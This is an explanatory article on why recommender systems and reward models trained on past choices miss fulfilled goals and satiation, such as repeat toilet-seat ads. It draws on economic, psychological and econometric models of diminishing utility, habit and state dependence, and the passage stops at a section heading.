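# Satiation and already-fulfilled goals in learned models of user preferences

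## What is a fulfilled goal, and why would a model of preferences miss it?

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts what a person will choose or like from what people have chosen before. Shops use such models to decide which products to show, music and television services use them to suggest what to play next, and AI developers use them to train assistants to give answers that people prefer. Most of these models assume that a choice is evidence of a liking, and that someone who likes a thing will probably want it, or something similar, again. This is right for many choices, but wrong when the choice removes the reason for choosing. Someone who buys a kettle because they had none no longer wants one after buying it. A fulfilled goal is a want that ends because the person has reached the state they wanted, such as owning a kettle.

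The best-known complaint about recommendations that ignore a fulfilled goal is a message to Amazon that Jac Rayner posted on Twitter on 6 April 2018. She had bought a toilet seat because she needed one ("Necessity, not desire. I do not collect them"), and she wrote that no email, however tempting, would persuade her to treat herself to another. Lucidworks' *How Amazon Can Fix Its Recommendations* reproduces the post and reports that it received over 404,000 likes.

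Amazon has an explanation for repeats like this, but it does not fit Rayner's case. On its help page *Recommendations*, Amazon says it suggests items by comparing what customers have bought, rated or said they own with other customers' activity. It says customers occasionally see something they have already bought, likely because the suggestion is a different edition, such as the paperback of a book they own in hardcover, that got past a filter meant to catch it. This explains a second copy of a novel, but a second toilet seat is usually a different product from a different maker, so a filter for editions would not stop it. *What does Amazon think it knows about you?* (Nimmo, 2026) reported in October that shoppers can now see the profile Amazon uses to personalize its suggestions.

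Some repeated ads come from "retargeting", in which advertisers show people products they looked at or put in a cart but didn't buy. Digital Trends attributes many misplaced ads to delays and gaps in the data passed between the systems involved, which can keep an ad running after the person has bought the product. Faster, more complete data would fix this, but it would not help a system that has a toilet seat purchase on record and treats it as a reason to show more toilet seats.

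### What a choice does to a want

A choice can end a want, but it can also do several other things to it, and each calls for different behaviour afterwards.

| What happens to the want | Example | Term |
|---|---|---|
| The choice ends it | Buying a kettle | Fulfilled goal |
| The choice meets it for a while, and then it returns | Buying detergent | Renewable want |
| The choice dulls it, and it usually recovers with time | Playing a song five times | Satiation |
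| The choice leaves it as it was | Playing one record out of a liking for jazz | Standing preference |
| The choice strengthens it | Watching the first episodes of a series | Habit |
| It changes without any choice | The kettle breaks; a child outgrows nappies | Change of circumstances |

Renewable wants and wants dulled by satiation both fade and return, but on different schedules. The want for detergent returns when the box is empty, so its timing depends on the rate of use. The want for the song returns when the listener's enjoyment has recovered, which can't be determined by checking household supplies. Economists have formal models of satiation and habit, and group the two as state dependence, meaning that a person's past choices raise or lower that person's later wants.

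Which of these classes a purchase belongs to depends on the person's reason for buying, and only loosely on the product. Purchase records partly support sorting by product. *Portrait of an Online Shopper* (2015) found median gaps of 30 to 42 days between repeat purchases of the same pack of nappies, and 62 days for toilet paper. But the same list of most-repurchased items includes the DVD of *Frozen*, with a median gap of 12 days, even though one copy of a film is enough for most households. The paper suggests that people may have been buying extra copies as gifts, or that small stores may have been stocking up. Rayner's remark about not collecting toilet seats illustrates the same point, because a collector's purchase would look identical in Amazon's records, but the collector would welcome the emails.

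A purchase can also reverse what earlier behaviour meant. Someone who looks at ten kettles on Monday would probably like to see an eleventh. If they buy one on Tuesday, those ten views are no longer a reason to show them kettles. Shopping researchers distinguish substitutes, which a person buys instead of each other, from complements, which a person buys to go together. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Product Search and Recommendation Track* (2026) observes that people still choosing may be very interested in substitutes, while people who have bought probably do not want them and may want complements. *Complementary Recommendation in E-commerce* (2024) calls it meaningless to recommend a laptop to someone who has just bought one, and *Recommending Complementary Products in E-Commerce Push Notifications with a Mixture Model Approach* (2017) warns that such recommendations may make the buyer feel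 spammed.

Changes of circumstances are the hardest to detect because they leave no record when they happen. If a parent orders nappies every month and then stops, the shop knows only that the orders have stopped. The child may no longer need nappies, or the parent may have found a cheaper shop, and the missing orders fit both explanations about equally well.

### How a count of past use becomes a weight

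Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system treats as evidence of preference, such as clicks, plays and purchases. The person never states a preference, so the system has to infer it. In 2008 Hu, Koren and Volinsky described a method for doing this in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*. They built it for a television service with about 300,000 set-top boxes and 17,000 programmes.

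The method starts from a count, r, of how many times a given person has used a given item. From this it derives two numbers. The first is a preference, which is 1 if the person has used the item at all and 0 if not. The second is a confidence in that preference:

c = 1 + αr

The constant α sets how fast confidence grows with use, and Hu and colleagues found that 40 worked well. For a kettle bought once, c = 1 + 40 × 1 = 41. For a song played ten times, c = 1 + 40 × 10 = 401. For anything the person has never used, the preference is 0 and the confidence is only 1, since people leave most things unused because they don't know about them, not because they dislike them.

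The model then gives every person and every item a short list of numbers. To predict a person's preference for an item, it multiplies their two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training adjusts the lists to make the squared errors small, with each squared error multiplied by its confidence, so a mistake about the kettle counts 41 times as much as an equal mistake about a product the person never bought. Because each person's preferences for thousands of items must be predicted from a few dozen numbers, items that attract the same people end up with similar lists, and a person with a high predicted preference for one kettle tends to have high predicted preferences for others.

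Rearranging the same equations shows how this affects Rayner. The predicted preference for any item is a sum over the person's past actions, in which each term is the confidence attached to that action multiplied by the similarity between the old item and the new one. When the model scores a second toilet seat, the purchase of the first adds a term with a weight of 41 and probably a high similarity. The purchase therefore raises the predicted preference for another seat, even though it ended Rayner's desire for one.

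The first step discards the date of the choice. The set-top boxes recorded the time of every channel change, but r is a total over four weeks. A kettle bought yesterday and a kettle bought 27 days ago both get a confidence of 41. Ten plays of a song get 401 whether they happen in one evening or over the month, although the listener who played it ten times in one evening may be sick of it. The next step discards the effect of the choice, because using an item can move the preference from 0 to 1 but never back, and further use can only raise the confidence.

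Hu and colleagues stress that a larger count means more confidence, not a stronger liking, and give the example of a best-loved film that someone watches only once. They also point out that a purchase may be a gift and that a viewer may be asleep. For their experiments, they switched to a logarithmic version of the formula, which gives ten viewings only about an eighth more weight than one. They also gave less weight to each successive programme after a change of channel, halving the third and nearly erasing the fifth, because they reasoned that the television had probably been left on. This last correction uses time, but only to account for inattention. None of the adjustments lets one viewing lower the predicted preference for another.

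The assumption does little harm for television, because people return to the same programmes every week. The method did well even on programmes that a viewer had not watched during the four weeks of training data. Those that the viewer then watched in the following week were, on average, 8.35% of the way down the ranked list of all programmes, compared with 16.46% for a ranking by popularity alone. The assumption is less likely to hold for a shop that sells both kettles and detergent.

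### How pairwise choices become fixed scores

AI developers more often learn preferences from comparisons. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, a function that scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. The Bradley-Terry rule usually links the choices to the scores, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as the basis of the most common training objective for reward models.

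The rule gives each option a positive number, its strength. If option A has strength a and option B has strength b, then

P(A over B) = a / (a + b)

An option of strength 3 beats an option of strength 1 three times in four. Reward models normally use the logarithms of the strengths as scores, which can take any value. If A has score s and B has score t, then P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(t − s)), so only the difference between the scores matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states the assumption that each option has an underlying strength and that the observed choices are a noisy reflection of it.

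A change in what someone wants then looks like noise. Suppose a shopper who has no kettle picks a kettle over a toaster in three out of four comparisons. The best-fitting strengths are 3 for the kettle and 1 for the toaster, so the predicted chance of picking the kettle is 75%. The shopper then buys a kettle and picks the toaster in all of the next four comparisons. Fitted to all eight choices, the rule gives the kettle a chance of 3/8, or 37.5%, which is too low before the purchase and too high after it. The result is the same whatever order the eight choices are in.

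The rule also has no zero point, because adding 5 to every score leaves the differences, and so the predictions, unchanged. A reward model of this kind can rank one kettle above another for a person who wants neither, but its scores don't show the level below which the person would rather have no kettle.

A standard training example for a reward model consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, so the date and effect of the user's last choice could enter only through the prompt. If the prompt mentions that the user bought a kettle yesterday, the model can learn to score kettle advice lower in that setting, provided the training data include enough comparisons where such a fact decided the matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the Bradley-Terry model deliberately minimal and says that its merit is a simple training objective, not a full account of why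 preferences vary. Elo-type chess ratings, which are closely related, change after every game, but *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that learning from a stored set of comparisons may lose this ability to correct errors.

### False continuation and false retirement

False continuation is acting on a want that the person has already met, as in Rayner's emails. The opposite error, false retirement, is dropping a want that is still open or has returned. Examples are a shop that never mentions detergent again to someone who has bought it once, or a music service that permanently hides a favourite song after a week of heavy play.

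Never suggesting anything a person has already had prevents false continuation but causes false retirement. Research has often built in this rule. *Sequence-Aware Recommender Systems* (2018) points out that the traditional formulation of the recommendation problem, filling in the blank cells of a table of people and items, does not consider repeat suggestions, even though a shop can sensibly suggest consumables again after some weeks or months. Hu and colleagues wanted to reward discovery, so they removed from their main test every programme that a viewer had already watched in the training weeks. The test therefore gave no credit for predicting repeat viewing, although they acknowledged that their system predicted it much better than first viewing and was also useful for reminding viewers not to miss a favourite show.

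Narrower fixes have the same side effect on a smaller scale. *Personalized Category Frequency prediction for Buy It Again recommendations* (2023) describes a retailer's list of things to reorder. Shoppers complained that it included recent purchases they did not want again, such as a new flavour of yogurt they had tried. The developers then limited the list to items that the shopper had bought at least twice in the past six months. This rule excludes a yogurt that the shopper disliked, but also one that they tried for the first time last week and loved. A water filter that a household replaces every seven months can never qualify.

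The two errors trade off because the system must act on a guess. Suppose it estimates a probability q that a want is still open. If wrongly continuing causes a loss of x and wrongly stopping causes a loss of y, then continuing has an expected loss of (1 − q)x and stopping has an expected loss of qy, so continuing is better when q is greater than x / (x + y). Raising that threshold prevents some false continuations but adds some false retirements, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a better estimate of q can reduce both errors, and that requires information about when the last choice happened and how it affected the want.

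How much a mistake matters also depends on who bears it. An unwanted email costs a shop almost nothing, while a missed sale costs it a good deal. If a missed sale costs 99 times as much as an unwanted email, the shop does best to email everyone with more than a 1% chance of wanting another toilet seat, even though nearly all of them, like Rayner, won't want one. The balance is different for an assistant that places orders by itself, because its mistake leaves somebody with a second kettle to send back.

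## How does economics describe wanting less after having more?

The preference models in the last section count a person's choices but don't account for how each choice affected the next. Economists have studied that effect since at least 1854, when the German economist Hermann Heinrich Gossen set out two laws about it. His first law, the principle of diminishing marginal utility, is that each further unit of a good adds less benefit than the one before. Economists call benefit "utility" and the benefit of one more unit "marginal utility".

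Under Gossen's second law, a person does best by dividing their money so that the last unit spent on each good brings the same benefit. Suppose coffee costs £1 a cup and pastries cost £2 each. The first three coffees of the day are worth 8, 6 and 3 to a customer, and the first three pastries are worth 16, 12 and 4. With £6 to spend, the customer should buy two of each. The second coffee adds 6 for £1, and the second pastry adds 12 for £2, which is also 6 per pound.

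The customer's receipt for two cups of coffee is evidence that they like coffee, but also that they had better uses for their money than a third cup. A model that only counts purchases, such as the one by Hu and colleagues, uses only the evidence that they like coffee.

An experiment with two monkeys shows marginal utility falling within a single day. In *Worth the work?* (2023), the monkeys chose between 0.2 ml and 0.25 ml of juice for the same effort. Early in a session, when they were thirsty, they strongly preferred the larger amount, but they picked the smaller one more often as they drank. The researchers divided each session into quarters by the amount drunk and estimated the utility of juice in each quarter. This utility fell over the session in both animals. Fitting one fixed set of scores to the whole session would have made the change look like noise, as it did for the shopper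 who bought a kettle partway through a series of comparisons.

### Adding less and doing harm

Under diminishing marginal utility, each additional unit of a good adds less benefit than the last, but people may never reach a point where they have enough. If the benefit of x cups of coffee is √x, the first cup adds 1.00, the second adds 0.41 and the hundredth still adds 0.05. Economists often assume a curve like this, which is concave (it gets less steep) but never stops rising. With such a curve, only the price stops people from buying more, and they would accept any number of free cups.

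A single-peaked curve has a best amount, and anything beyond it makes the person worse off. Suppose x slices of cake give 4√x of pleasure and x of discomfort. The net benefit peaks at 4 after four slices, then falls to 3 after nine and 0 after sixteen. Coombs and Avrunin (1977), in *Single-Peaked Functions and the Theory of Preference*, studied how these peaks arise from good and bad components such as pleasure and pain. They concluded that a peak is inevitable with one component and quite likely with two, but has to be contrived with three or more.

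The distinction matters when acting on a guess about what a person wants. One unit too many only wastes money if the curve always rises, but if the curve peaks, the extra unit leaves the person worse off even when it is free. Rayner would have had to store a second toilet seat or throw it away, so her preference for toilet seats probably peaked at one.

### Satiation that wears off

Gossen's laws compare amounts without saying when the person consumes them. Economists usually add time through the discounted utility model, which works out the benefit of each period's consumption separately, gives later periods somewhat less weight, and adds them up. Yesterday's lunch has no effect on the benefit of today's. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Satiation in Discounted Utility*, changed this by carrying a level of satiation, y, from one period to the next:

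y(t) = γ(y(t−1) + x(t−1))

Here x is the amount consumed, and γ is a retention factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much satiation remains after one period. The benefit of consuming x is then

v(y + x) − v(y)

where v is an ordinary utility curve. A satiated person starts partway up the curve, where it is less steep, so the same amount adds less.

Suppose v is the square root, γ is 0.5, and someone plays a favourite song either every day or only on days one and three.

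| Day | Satiation, playing daily | Benefit, playing daily | Satiation, skipping day two | Benefit, skipping day two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

Skipping day two raises the benefit on day three from 0.46 to 0.62, but it lowers the three-day total from 1.97 to 1.62 because the listener loses the 0.52 they would have had on day two. The break is worth taking only if the listener has something else to play. If they alternate between two songs they like equally, and hearing one doesn't reduce the benefit of the other, the benefit settles at 0.58 a day, compared with 0.41 for one song played daily. Recommender researchers have used the same recursion to build bandits, which are models of repeated choice among options whose payoffs are learned only by trying them.

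The value of γ depends on the good and on the length of a period. When periods last a few seconds, γ is close to 1, so eating two slices of cake one after the other brings the same benefit as eating them together. When periods are long enough, γ approaches 0 and the model becomes the standard one, in which past consumption doesn't affect current utility. In *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation* (2007), Baucells and Sarin expect γ to stay large for films and holidays even when periods are long, since a trip to Hawaii may seem less attractive to someone who went last year.

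### Satiation with sweetness, not just with cake

In the example above, playing one song did not reduce the wish to hear the other. But having one thing often makes people want similar things less, because they tire of a quality the things share. A slice of chocolate cake can reduce the wish for ice cream because both are sweet.

McAlister (1981), in *A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety Seeking Behavior*, represented this by keeping a running total, or inventory, of each attribute a person has consumed. Everything they eat or drink adds to the inventories, which then shrink with time. Each attribute also has an ideal level. If I is the current inventory, X is the amount in the new item, L is the ideal level and w is the importance of the attribute, the attribute's contribution to the item's appeal is

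−w(I + X − L)²

This curve has a single peak, where the item brings the inventory exactly to the ideal. Suppose the ideal level of sweetness is 10, w is 1, and a slice of cake and a bowl of ice cream each contain 8 units. For someone who has had nothing sweet, eating the ice cream gives −4 and eating nothing gives −100, so the ice cream improves things by 96. Right after the cake, eating the ice cream gives −36 and eating nothing gives −4, so the ice cream makes things worse by 32. If the inventory halves overnight, eating the ice cream the next day improves things by 32. The person's taste for ice cream, which the model represents by w and L, is the same throughout.

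McAlister tested the model on 36 business students who kept diaries of their soft drinks over 81 days in 1978. Twice a week they also ranked ten drinks by how much they wanted each at that moment. She described the drinks by six attributes, including sweetness and fizziness, fitted the model to the first 50 days, and used it to predict what the students drank in the last 30. She guessed a daily retention factor of one half for every student and attribute. Even so, the model predicted their choices better than two versions of a model that treated each choice as independent of the others. The sample was small and the diaries were self-reported. No one estimated the retention factor from data until Sarigöllü did in *Satiation and switching* (1998).

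McAlister also worked out that ignoring the inventories makes the estimated ideal too low by exactly the size of the inventory at the time of asking, so a student who has just finished a cola seems to prefer less sweet drinks than they really do. Averaging over many occasions makes the estimate steadier but doesn't solve the problem. She describes someone who chooses a drink with no sweetness on one occasion and a very sweet one on the next. A model based on their average inventory would suggest a moderately sweet drink, which they wanted on neither occasion.

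### Dividing a budget among several things

People often choose several things at once and also decide how much of each to have, as when they divide a free day between reading, sport and seeing friends. Transport researchers use a model of such choices by Chandra Bhat, an engineer at the University of Texas. Bhat (2007), in *The Multiple Discrete-Continuous Extreme Value (MDCEV) Model*, gives the total utility as a sum with one term for each good:

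U = Σ (γ/α) ψ [(x/γ + 1)^α − 1]

Each good has its own x, ψ, γ and α. The amount consumed is x, and ψ is the marginal utility of the very first bit. Bhat's γ is unrelated to the retention factor of Baucells and Sarin. The main satiation parameter is α, which can't be above 1. The role of each is clearer in the marginal utility:

ψ(x/γ + 1)^(α−1)

When α is 1, the marginal utility stays at ψ however much the person has, so there is no satiation. Lower values of α make the marginal utility fall faster. For example, if ψ and γ are both 1, the marginal utility after three hours of reading is 1 when α is 1, 0.5 when α is 0.5, and 0.25 when α is 0. A larger γ makes the marginal utility fall more slowly.

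Satiation explains why people spread their time or money across different uses. Suppose a person has ten hours to divide between reading and sport, and ψ is 2 for reading and 1 for sport. With no satiation, they would read for all ten hours. With α at 0 and γ at 1 for both activities, they read for seven hours and play sport for three. The marginal utility of both is then 0.25, as Gossen's second law requires. If they had an hour or less, they would only read, because the first minute of sport would add less utility than another minute of reading. The model therefore predicts which activities a person takes up and how long they spend on each. It also multiplies ψ by a random term for whatever the researcher can't observe, so its predictions are probabilities.

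The two satiation parameters are hard to tell apart because different pairs of values give similar curves. If γ is 1 and α is 0.5, marginal utility after three hours is half its starting value, and the same is true if γ is 3 and α is 0. Bhat therefore recommends fixing one of them and estimating the other.

Bhat's formula leaves out effects between goods and recovery over time, both of which the earlier models include. The marginal utility of each good depends only on how much of that good the person has, so cake has no effect on the appeal of ice cream, and the formula covers only a single period. As with the square root, marginal utility never turns negative. With a very low α, the curve is nearly flat after the first small amount, which is the closest the formula comes to representing a fulfilled goal.

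### Things that people keep

Someone who owns a kettle doesn't want a second one because the first still works. Economists treat durable goods such as kettles as a stock that provides a service over time, so the benefit of buying another depends on what the person already owns. Suppose a kettle breaks down once in ten years and its owner takes three days to replace it. A spare would be useful for those three days, an average of 0.3 days a year, which is less than a thousandth of the use the household gets from the first.

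The satiation formula can imitate satiation with a durable good such as a kettle, but only with unusual settings. If v is the square root, even a γ of 1 gives a second kettle a benefit of 0.41, when its real value is close to nothing. The curve of v would have to go flat after one unit, and γ would have to be close enough to 1 for satiation to last for years. Baucells and Sarin recommend modelling durable consumption as a flow over time, giving the example of tennis lessons. A second lesson soon after the first makes the most of what the player has learned, while waiting lets them recover, so there is a best interval between the two.

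Demand for a durable good returns as the good wears out. The standard model of this comes from *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), which studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. According to notes on the model by Iskhakov, an economist at the Australian National University, each bus came in once a month, and Zurcher chose between ordinary maintenance and replacing the engine. In the model, he uses the engine's accumulated mileage to weigh the cost of a new engine now against the cost of continuing to run the old one. Replacement resets the mileage to zero, and the process starts again.

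Suppose an engine costs 8, and its upkeep costs 1 in the first year and rises by 1 each year after that. Replacing it every three years costs an average of 4.67 a year, every four years 4.50 and every five years 4.60, so four years is best. The owner wants a new engine least just after replacing the old one, and wants one more as the engine is used.

Zurcher could read the mileage of every bus, but a shop can't see how worn its customers' kettles are. Two people who bought the same kettle on the same day may need new ones years apart.

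### When past use increases wanting

Consuming some goods instead makes people want more of them. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, describe people who become addicted even though they plan ahead to get the most benefit over their whole lives. In their theory, past consumption of an addictive good raises consumption now, and the addiction is strong when this effect is large.

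A strong effect can make a steady level of use unstable. As a rough illustration, suppose someone smokes ten cigarettes a day, and any departure from ten grows by half each week. If they smoke eleven a day, they will smoke 11.5 the next week and 12.25 the week after. If they smoke nine, they will drop to 8.5, then 7.75, and stop within two months. Becker and Murphy use this instability to explain why small changes can lead to large increases or to abstention, and why people end strong addictions by stopping all at once.

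Past consumption can make a person enjoy something less but want it more. Baucells and Sarin show how by adding habit to their satiation model as a reference level, r, that moves towards the person's recent consumption. The benefit becomes v(y + x − r) − v(y). For example, someone consumed one unit yesterday, and their satiation and reference levels are both now 0.5. With v as the square root again, another unit today brings a benefit of 0.29, compared with 0.52 without the habit. But going without now brings −0.71 instead of 0. The person has more reason to choose the unit because the difference between having it and going without has grown from 0.52 to 1.00.

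A system that learns from choices alone would detect only the stronger want. It would correctly predict that the smoker will buy more cigarettes, but it could not determine whether the smoker is glad to want them. The philosopher Jon Elster has made a related objection, that the theory of rational addiction does not fit the ambivalence of many addicts or their wish for more self-control. Still, some studies support one of the theory's main predictions, that people cut down now when they expect the price to rise later.

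### How enjoyment falls and recovers

Psychologists call the fall in enjoyment with repetition "hedonic decline". In *Desire over Time* (2015), the psychologist Joseph Redden argues that satiation is mostly not physical, contrary to the common explanation that the body has had enough. Liking for a food can drop within a couple of minutes, which is too fast for digestion to be the cause, and the drop has little to do with how many calories the person has eaten.

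Some of the evidence fits McAlister's model well. In a standard experiment, people taste and rate several foods, eat one until they choose to stop, and then rate them all again. Their liking falls most for the food they ate, and it falls more for foods that share its flavour, texture, shape or smell than for the rest.

Redden nevertheless rejects the idea that satiation is just a running inventory, because it also depends on what people remember and notice. Amnesia and distraction both reduce it, and people can become satiated just by imagining that they are eating something. In one of his experiments, people tired of the same assortment of jellybeans more slowly when the labels named the flavours than when they only said "jellybean". *How consumers continue enjoying their favorite experiences* (2009), by Galak, Redden and Kruger, reports that people sick of a song or another favourite recover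 faster if they think about the variety of similar things they have experienced since. *Better Together* (2024) reports that grouping similar items can slow the decline in enjoyment, whereas an inventory model would generally favour spreading them out. Two people with identical listening histories may therefore be satiated to different degrees, and a formula based only on amounts and dates cannot capture the difference.

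Recovery time also varies widely. Redden describes a study in which people ate the same macaroni cheese once a week for five weeks with no sign of satiation. In another, people heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times and had apparently recovered little after three weeks. In the recursion, γ was close to 0 over a week for the macaroni and close to 1 over three weeks for the song. Si, Hu and Dai (2025) report in *Lack of Autonomy and Spontaneous Recovery from Hedonic Decline* that, in four laboratory studies, people recovered more slowly when their freedom to choose was restricted.

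Repetition does not always reduce liking. People who ate an unfamiliar yogurt every day for a week expected to like it less by the end, but they liked it more. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* suggests that studies of repeated images may have conflicting results because their methods differ. Studies that find increased liking usually show the images first and ask for ratings afterwards, while those that find a decline ask people to judge the images throughout.

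Unpleasant reactions seem to last longer than pleasant ones. Yartsev, John and Ayduk (2025) ran two experiments, with 104 and 211 people, in which participants saw the same images repeatedly and rated how they felt (*Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive?*). Reactions to the positive images faded faster. If the same is true of advertising, annoyance at a repeated advert may outlast any pleasure it gave at first.

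People are poor judges of their own satiation. Redden reports that breaks in a massage kept it enjoyable for longer, yet people choosing in advance preferred a massage without breaks. A music service therefore could not rely on listeners to say how soon they would want to hear a song again.

Their past reactions may be a better guide. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* (2022) found that people's enjoyment follows one of three patterns: little decline, steady decline, or rapid decline from the start. Each person's pattern was fairly stable over time and across experiences, and it was linked to whether and when they chose to repeat an experience. How quickly someone tired of one song therefore gives a service some basis for predicting how quickly they will tire of the next.

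## Can satiation be told from records of choices?

To use the models in the last section, a company has to estimate how much people satiate, and usually its only data is a record of who chose what and when. Comparing people who bought a product last week with people who didn't fails to separate the effect of buying it from the tastes that led to the purchase, because the buyers are more likely to be people who like the product.

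Suppose a pizza delivery app has 100 keen users, who each order in a given week with probability 0.8, and 100 occasional users, who each order with probability 0.2. An order lowers that user's probability of ordering the next week by 0.1, so every user satiates.

| | Keen users | Occasional users | Share who order in week two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered in week one | 80 people, of whom 56 order again | 20 people, of whom 2 order again | 58% |
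| Did not order in week one | 20 people, of whom 16 order | 80 people, of whom 16 order | 32% |

People who ordered in week one are 26 percentage points more likely to order in week two than those who didn't, even though ordering made each of them less likely to order again. Four-fifths of the buyers are keen users and four-fifths of the non-buyers are occasional ones, so without satiation the gap would have been 36 points. For the two groups to be equally likely to order in week two, an order would have to cut a keen user's probability from 0.8 to 0.4 and an occasional user's to zero.

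The 58% is still a correct prediction. If the app can send only 100 people an advert in week two and has data only on who ordered in week one, it will reach more of the people likely to order by picking those who did. But it would be a mistake to treat the 26 points as the effect of ordering, because the app would then advertise to people straight after an order, when each of them is less likely than usual to want another.

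### True state dependence and differences among people

Labour economists ran into the same problem when they studied unemployment. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed later, and *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) sets out two explanations. One, which Heckman calls true state dependence, is that unemployment changes people's preferences, prices or constraints, so that an otherwise identical person who had kept their job would be less likely to be unemployed later. The other, which he calls spurious state dependence, is that people differ in lasting ways the data don't record, and past unemployment only shows who is prone to it. A short-term jobs programme has lasting benefits only under the first explanation.

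Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns of red and black balls. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from their own urn, and a red ball means that the event happens. If all the urns have the same mix and people put each ball back, past draws don't predict later ones. If the mixes differ, past draws predict later ones because they are evidence of what is in the urn, but drawing a ball still doesn't change the urn's contents. True state dependence arises when drawing a ball does change them, for example if more red balls are added after each red draw. Heckman also considers urns in which someone swaps a random handful of balls after every draw, whatever colour was drawn. Past draws then still help predict later ones for a while, but less so as time passes.

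In Heckman's example, drawing a red ball makes the next red ball more likely, as habit does. To represent satiation, drawing a red ball would have to remove some red balls for a time. The pizza users have urns with different mixes, and each red ball they draw removes a few other red balls. The random swaps are like the changes of circumstances in the first section, such as a child outgrowing nappies.

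Heckman's remedy for differences among people is to give each person a separate baseline. In a simple version,

purchase now = a + b × (past purchases) + error

where a is the person's own baseline and b is the effect of the past, positive for habit and negative for satiation. If an analyst uses one baseline for everybody, each person's unusual keenness ends up in the error. Keen people also have more past purchases, so the estimate of b comes out too high. For the pizza app, counting only the previous week's order, b is +0.26 with a shared baseline. With separate baselines and a long enough record it is −0.10, because a keen user orders in 70% of the weeks that follow an order and in 80% of the others.

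Heckman applied a more elaborate version to the employment of married women. Among women past their childbearing years, past work still raised current employment, but methods that accounted poorly for differences among women greatly overstated the effect. Among younger women, the effect was weak.

Separate baselines can mislead when the record is short. Suppose an app has three weeks of data on each of many people, who order in half of all weeks and don't satiate. For each person who ordered in week one or two, an analyst calculates the share of those orders that were followed by another the next week. The average across people is 42%, not 50%, because someone who ordered in both weeks counts no more than someone who ordered in one. The analyst could easily mistake this for satiation. Fitting a separate baseline to a short record causes a similar error.

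Baselines can also change over time. Heckman found that the unrecorded influences on women's employment were less similar the further apart in time two decisions were, so a fixed baseline does not describe them well. If someone has a six-week craze for pizza, their orders will cluster even if no order affects the next, and a model with a fixed baseline will wrongly indicate a habit. This could hide a modest satiation effect.

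### Loyalty variables and tests for inertia

Marketing researchers have mostly looked for the upward effect, which they call loyalty or inertia. Guadagni and Little studied 32 weeks of ground coffee purchases by 100 households in *A Logit Model of Brand Choice Calibrated on Scanner Data* (1983). They used a household's loyalty to the brand and the pack size, along with the shelf price, price cuts and store promotions, to predict which coffee it would pick. Their model is a logit, which extends the Bradley-Terry rule from the first section to more than two options.

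The loyalty variable is a running average of past purchases in which older purchases count for less. With an illustrative weight of 0.8 on the past, it works like this:

new loyalty = 0.8 × old loyalty + 0.2 if the household just bought the brand

If a household's loyalty to a brand is 0.5, it rises to 0.6 when the household buys the brand, then falls to 0.48 when it buys another. This is nearly the same arithmetic as Baucells and Sarin's satiation level, which also rises with each act of consumption and fades afterwards. The two differ in the direction of their effect, so the running average represents loyalty if its fitted coefficient is positive, and satiation or a taste for variety if it is negative.

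But households that have always preferred a brand also have high running averages for it, which pushes the coefficient up. *Accounting for Heterogeneity and Nonstationarity in a Cross-Sectional Model of Consumer Purchase* made this objection in 1993, arguing that the variable cannot properly separate differences between households from changes within a household. *A Guadagni Little Likelihood Can Have Multiple Maxima* adds that more than one set of estimates can look like the best fit, so an analyst may settle on the wrong one. It also notes that the model is still widely used, often as a benchmark for new ones.

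Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, tested whether apparent inertia only reflects differences in taste between households. They allowed tastes to vary flexibly across households and still found that buying a product made people more likely to buy it again. They also ruled out drifting tastes, the equivalent of the pizza craze, as the explanation. Shuffling the order of each household's purchases is one way to check such a result. It preserves the household's overall tastes but removes any effect of one purchase on the next, so any inertia a model still finds in the shuffled data must come from differences in taste.

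Even a careful model needs an assumption about the purchases made before the record began. The first recorded purchase reflects both the household's tastes and whatever it bought earlier, and ignoring the earlier purchases confuses the two. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, found that common shortcuts can make the estimated effect of past purchases wrong by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even with fairly long records. They instead estimate the household's unseen starting state along with the other unknowns.

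Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, prove that without assumptions of this kind, choice data alone are always compatible with households having no brand loyalty. They compare what a household would buy today if it had last bought brand A with what it would buy if it had last bought brand B. A loyal household would buy the same brand again, and one that likes variety would switch. Only one of the two situations ever happens, so the data never show both choices. Whatever the record looks like, each household might have made the same choices regardless of its past, with tastes that happened to change from week to week. The same argument applies to satiation.

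Kong and colleagues then add assumptions that economists commonly make about demand. With these assumptions, loyalty accounts for at least 10.8% and at most 72.2% of choices across the grocery categories they studied. The lower figure is good evidence that some loyalty exists, but the range is too wide to help much in setting a reminder schedule.

Another approach is to find people who switched brands for reasons unrelated to taste. Levine and Seiler say the ideal would be to assign customers to switch at random, but they used hurricanes instead. Before a hurricane, people buy so much bottled water that stores run out of some brands, and households have to take whichever is left. In *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, they report that households returned to their earlier buying pattern immediately after the storm, with no detectable effect from the brand they had been forced to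 buy. The usual method, which relies on price changes, indicated state dependence in the same product category. One forced purchase of water is a weak test for coffee or music, where people have more to get used to or tire of. Still, the disagreement between the two methods suggests that some of the inertia reported in this literature comes from the models.

Most of this research also looks only at which brand people choose when they make a purchase. Kong and colleagues leave out weeks without a purchase when they estimate loyalty, which is reasonable for a study of brands. But this omits the evidence of satiation when someone buys coffee and then wants none for a fortnight. A study can therefore find strong loyalty to a coffee brand among people whose desire for coffee keeps rising and falling.

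### The stock at home

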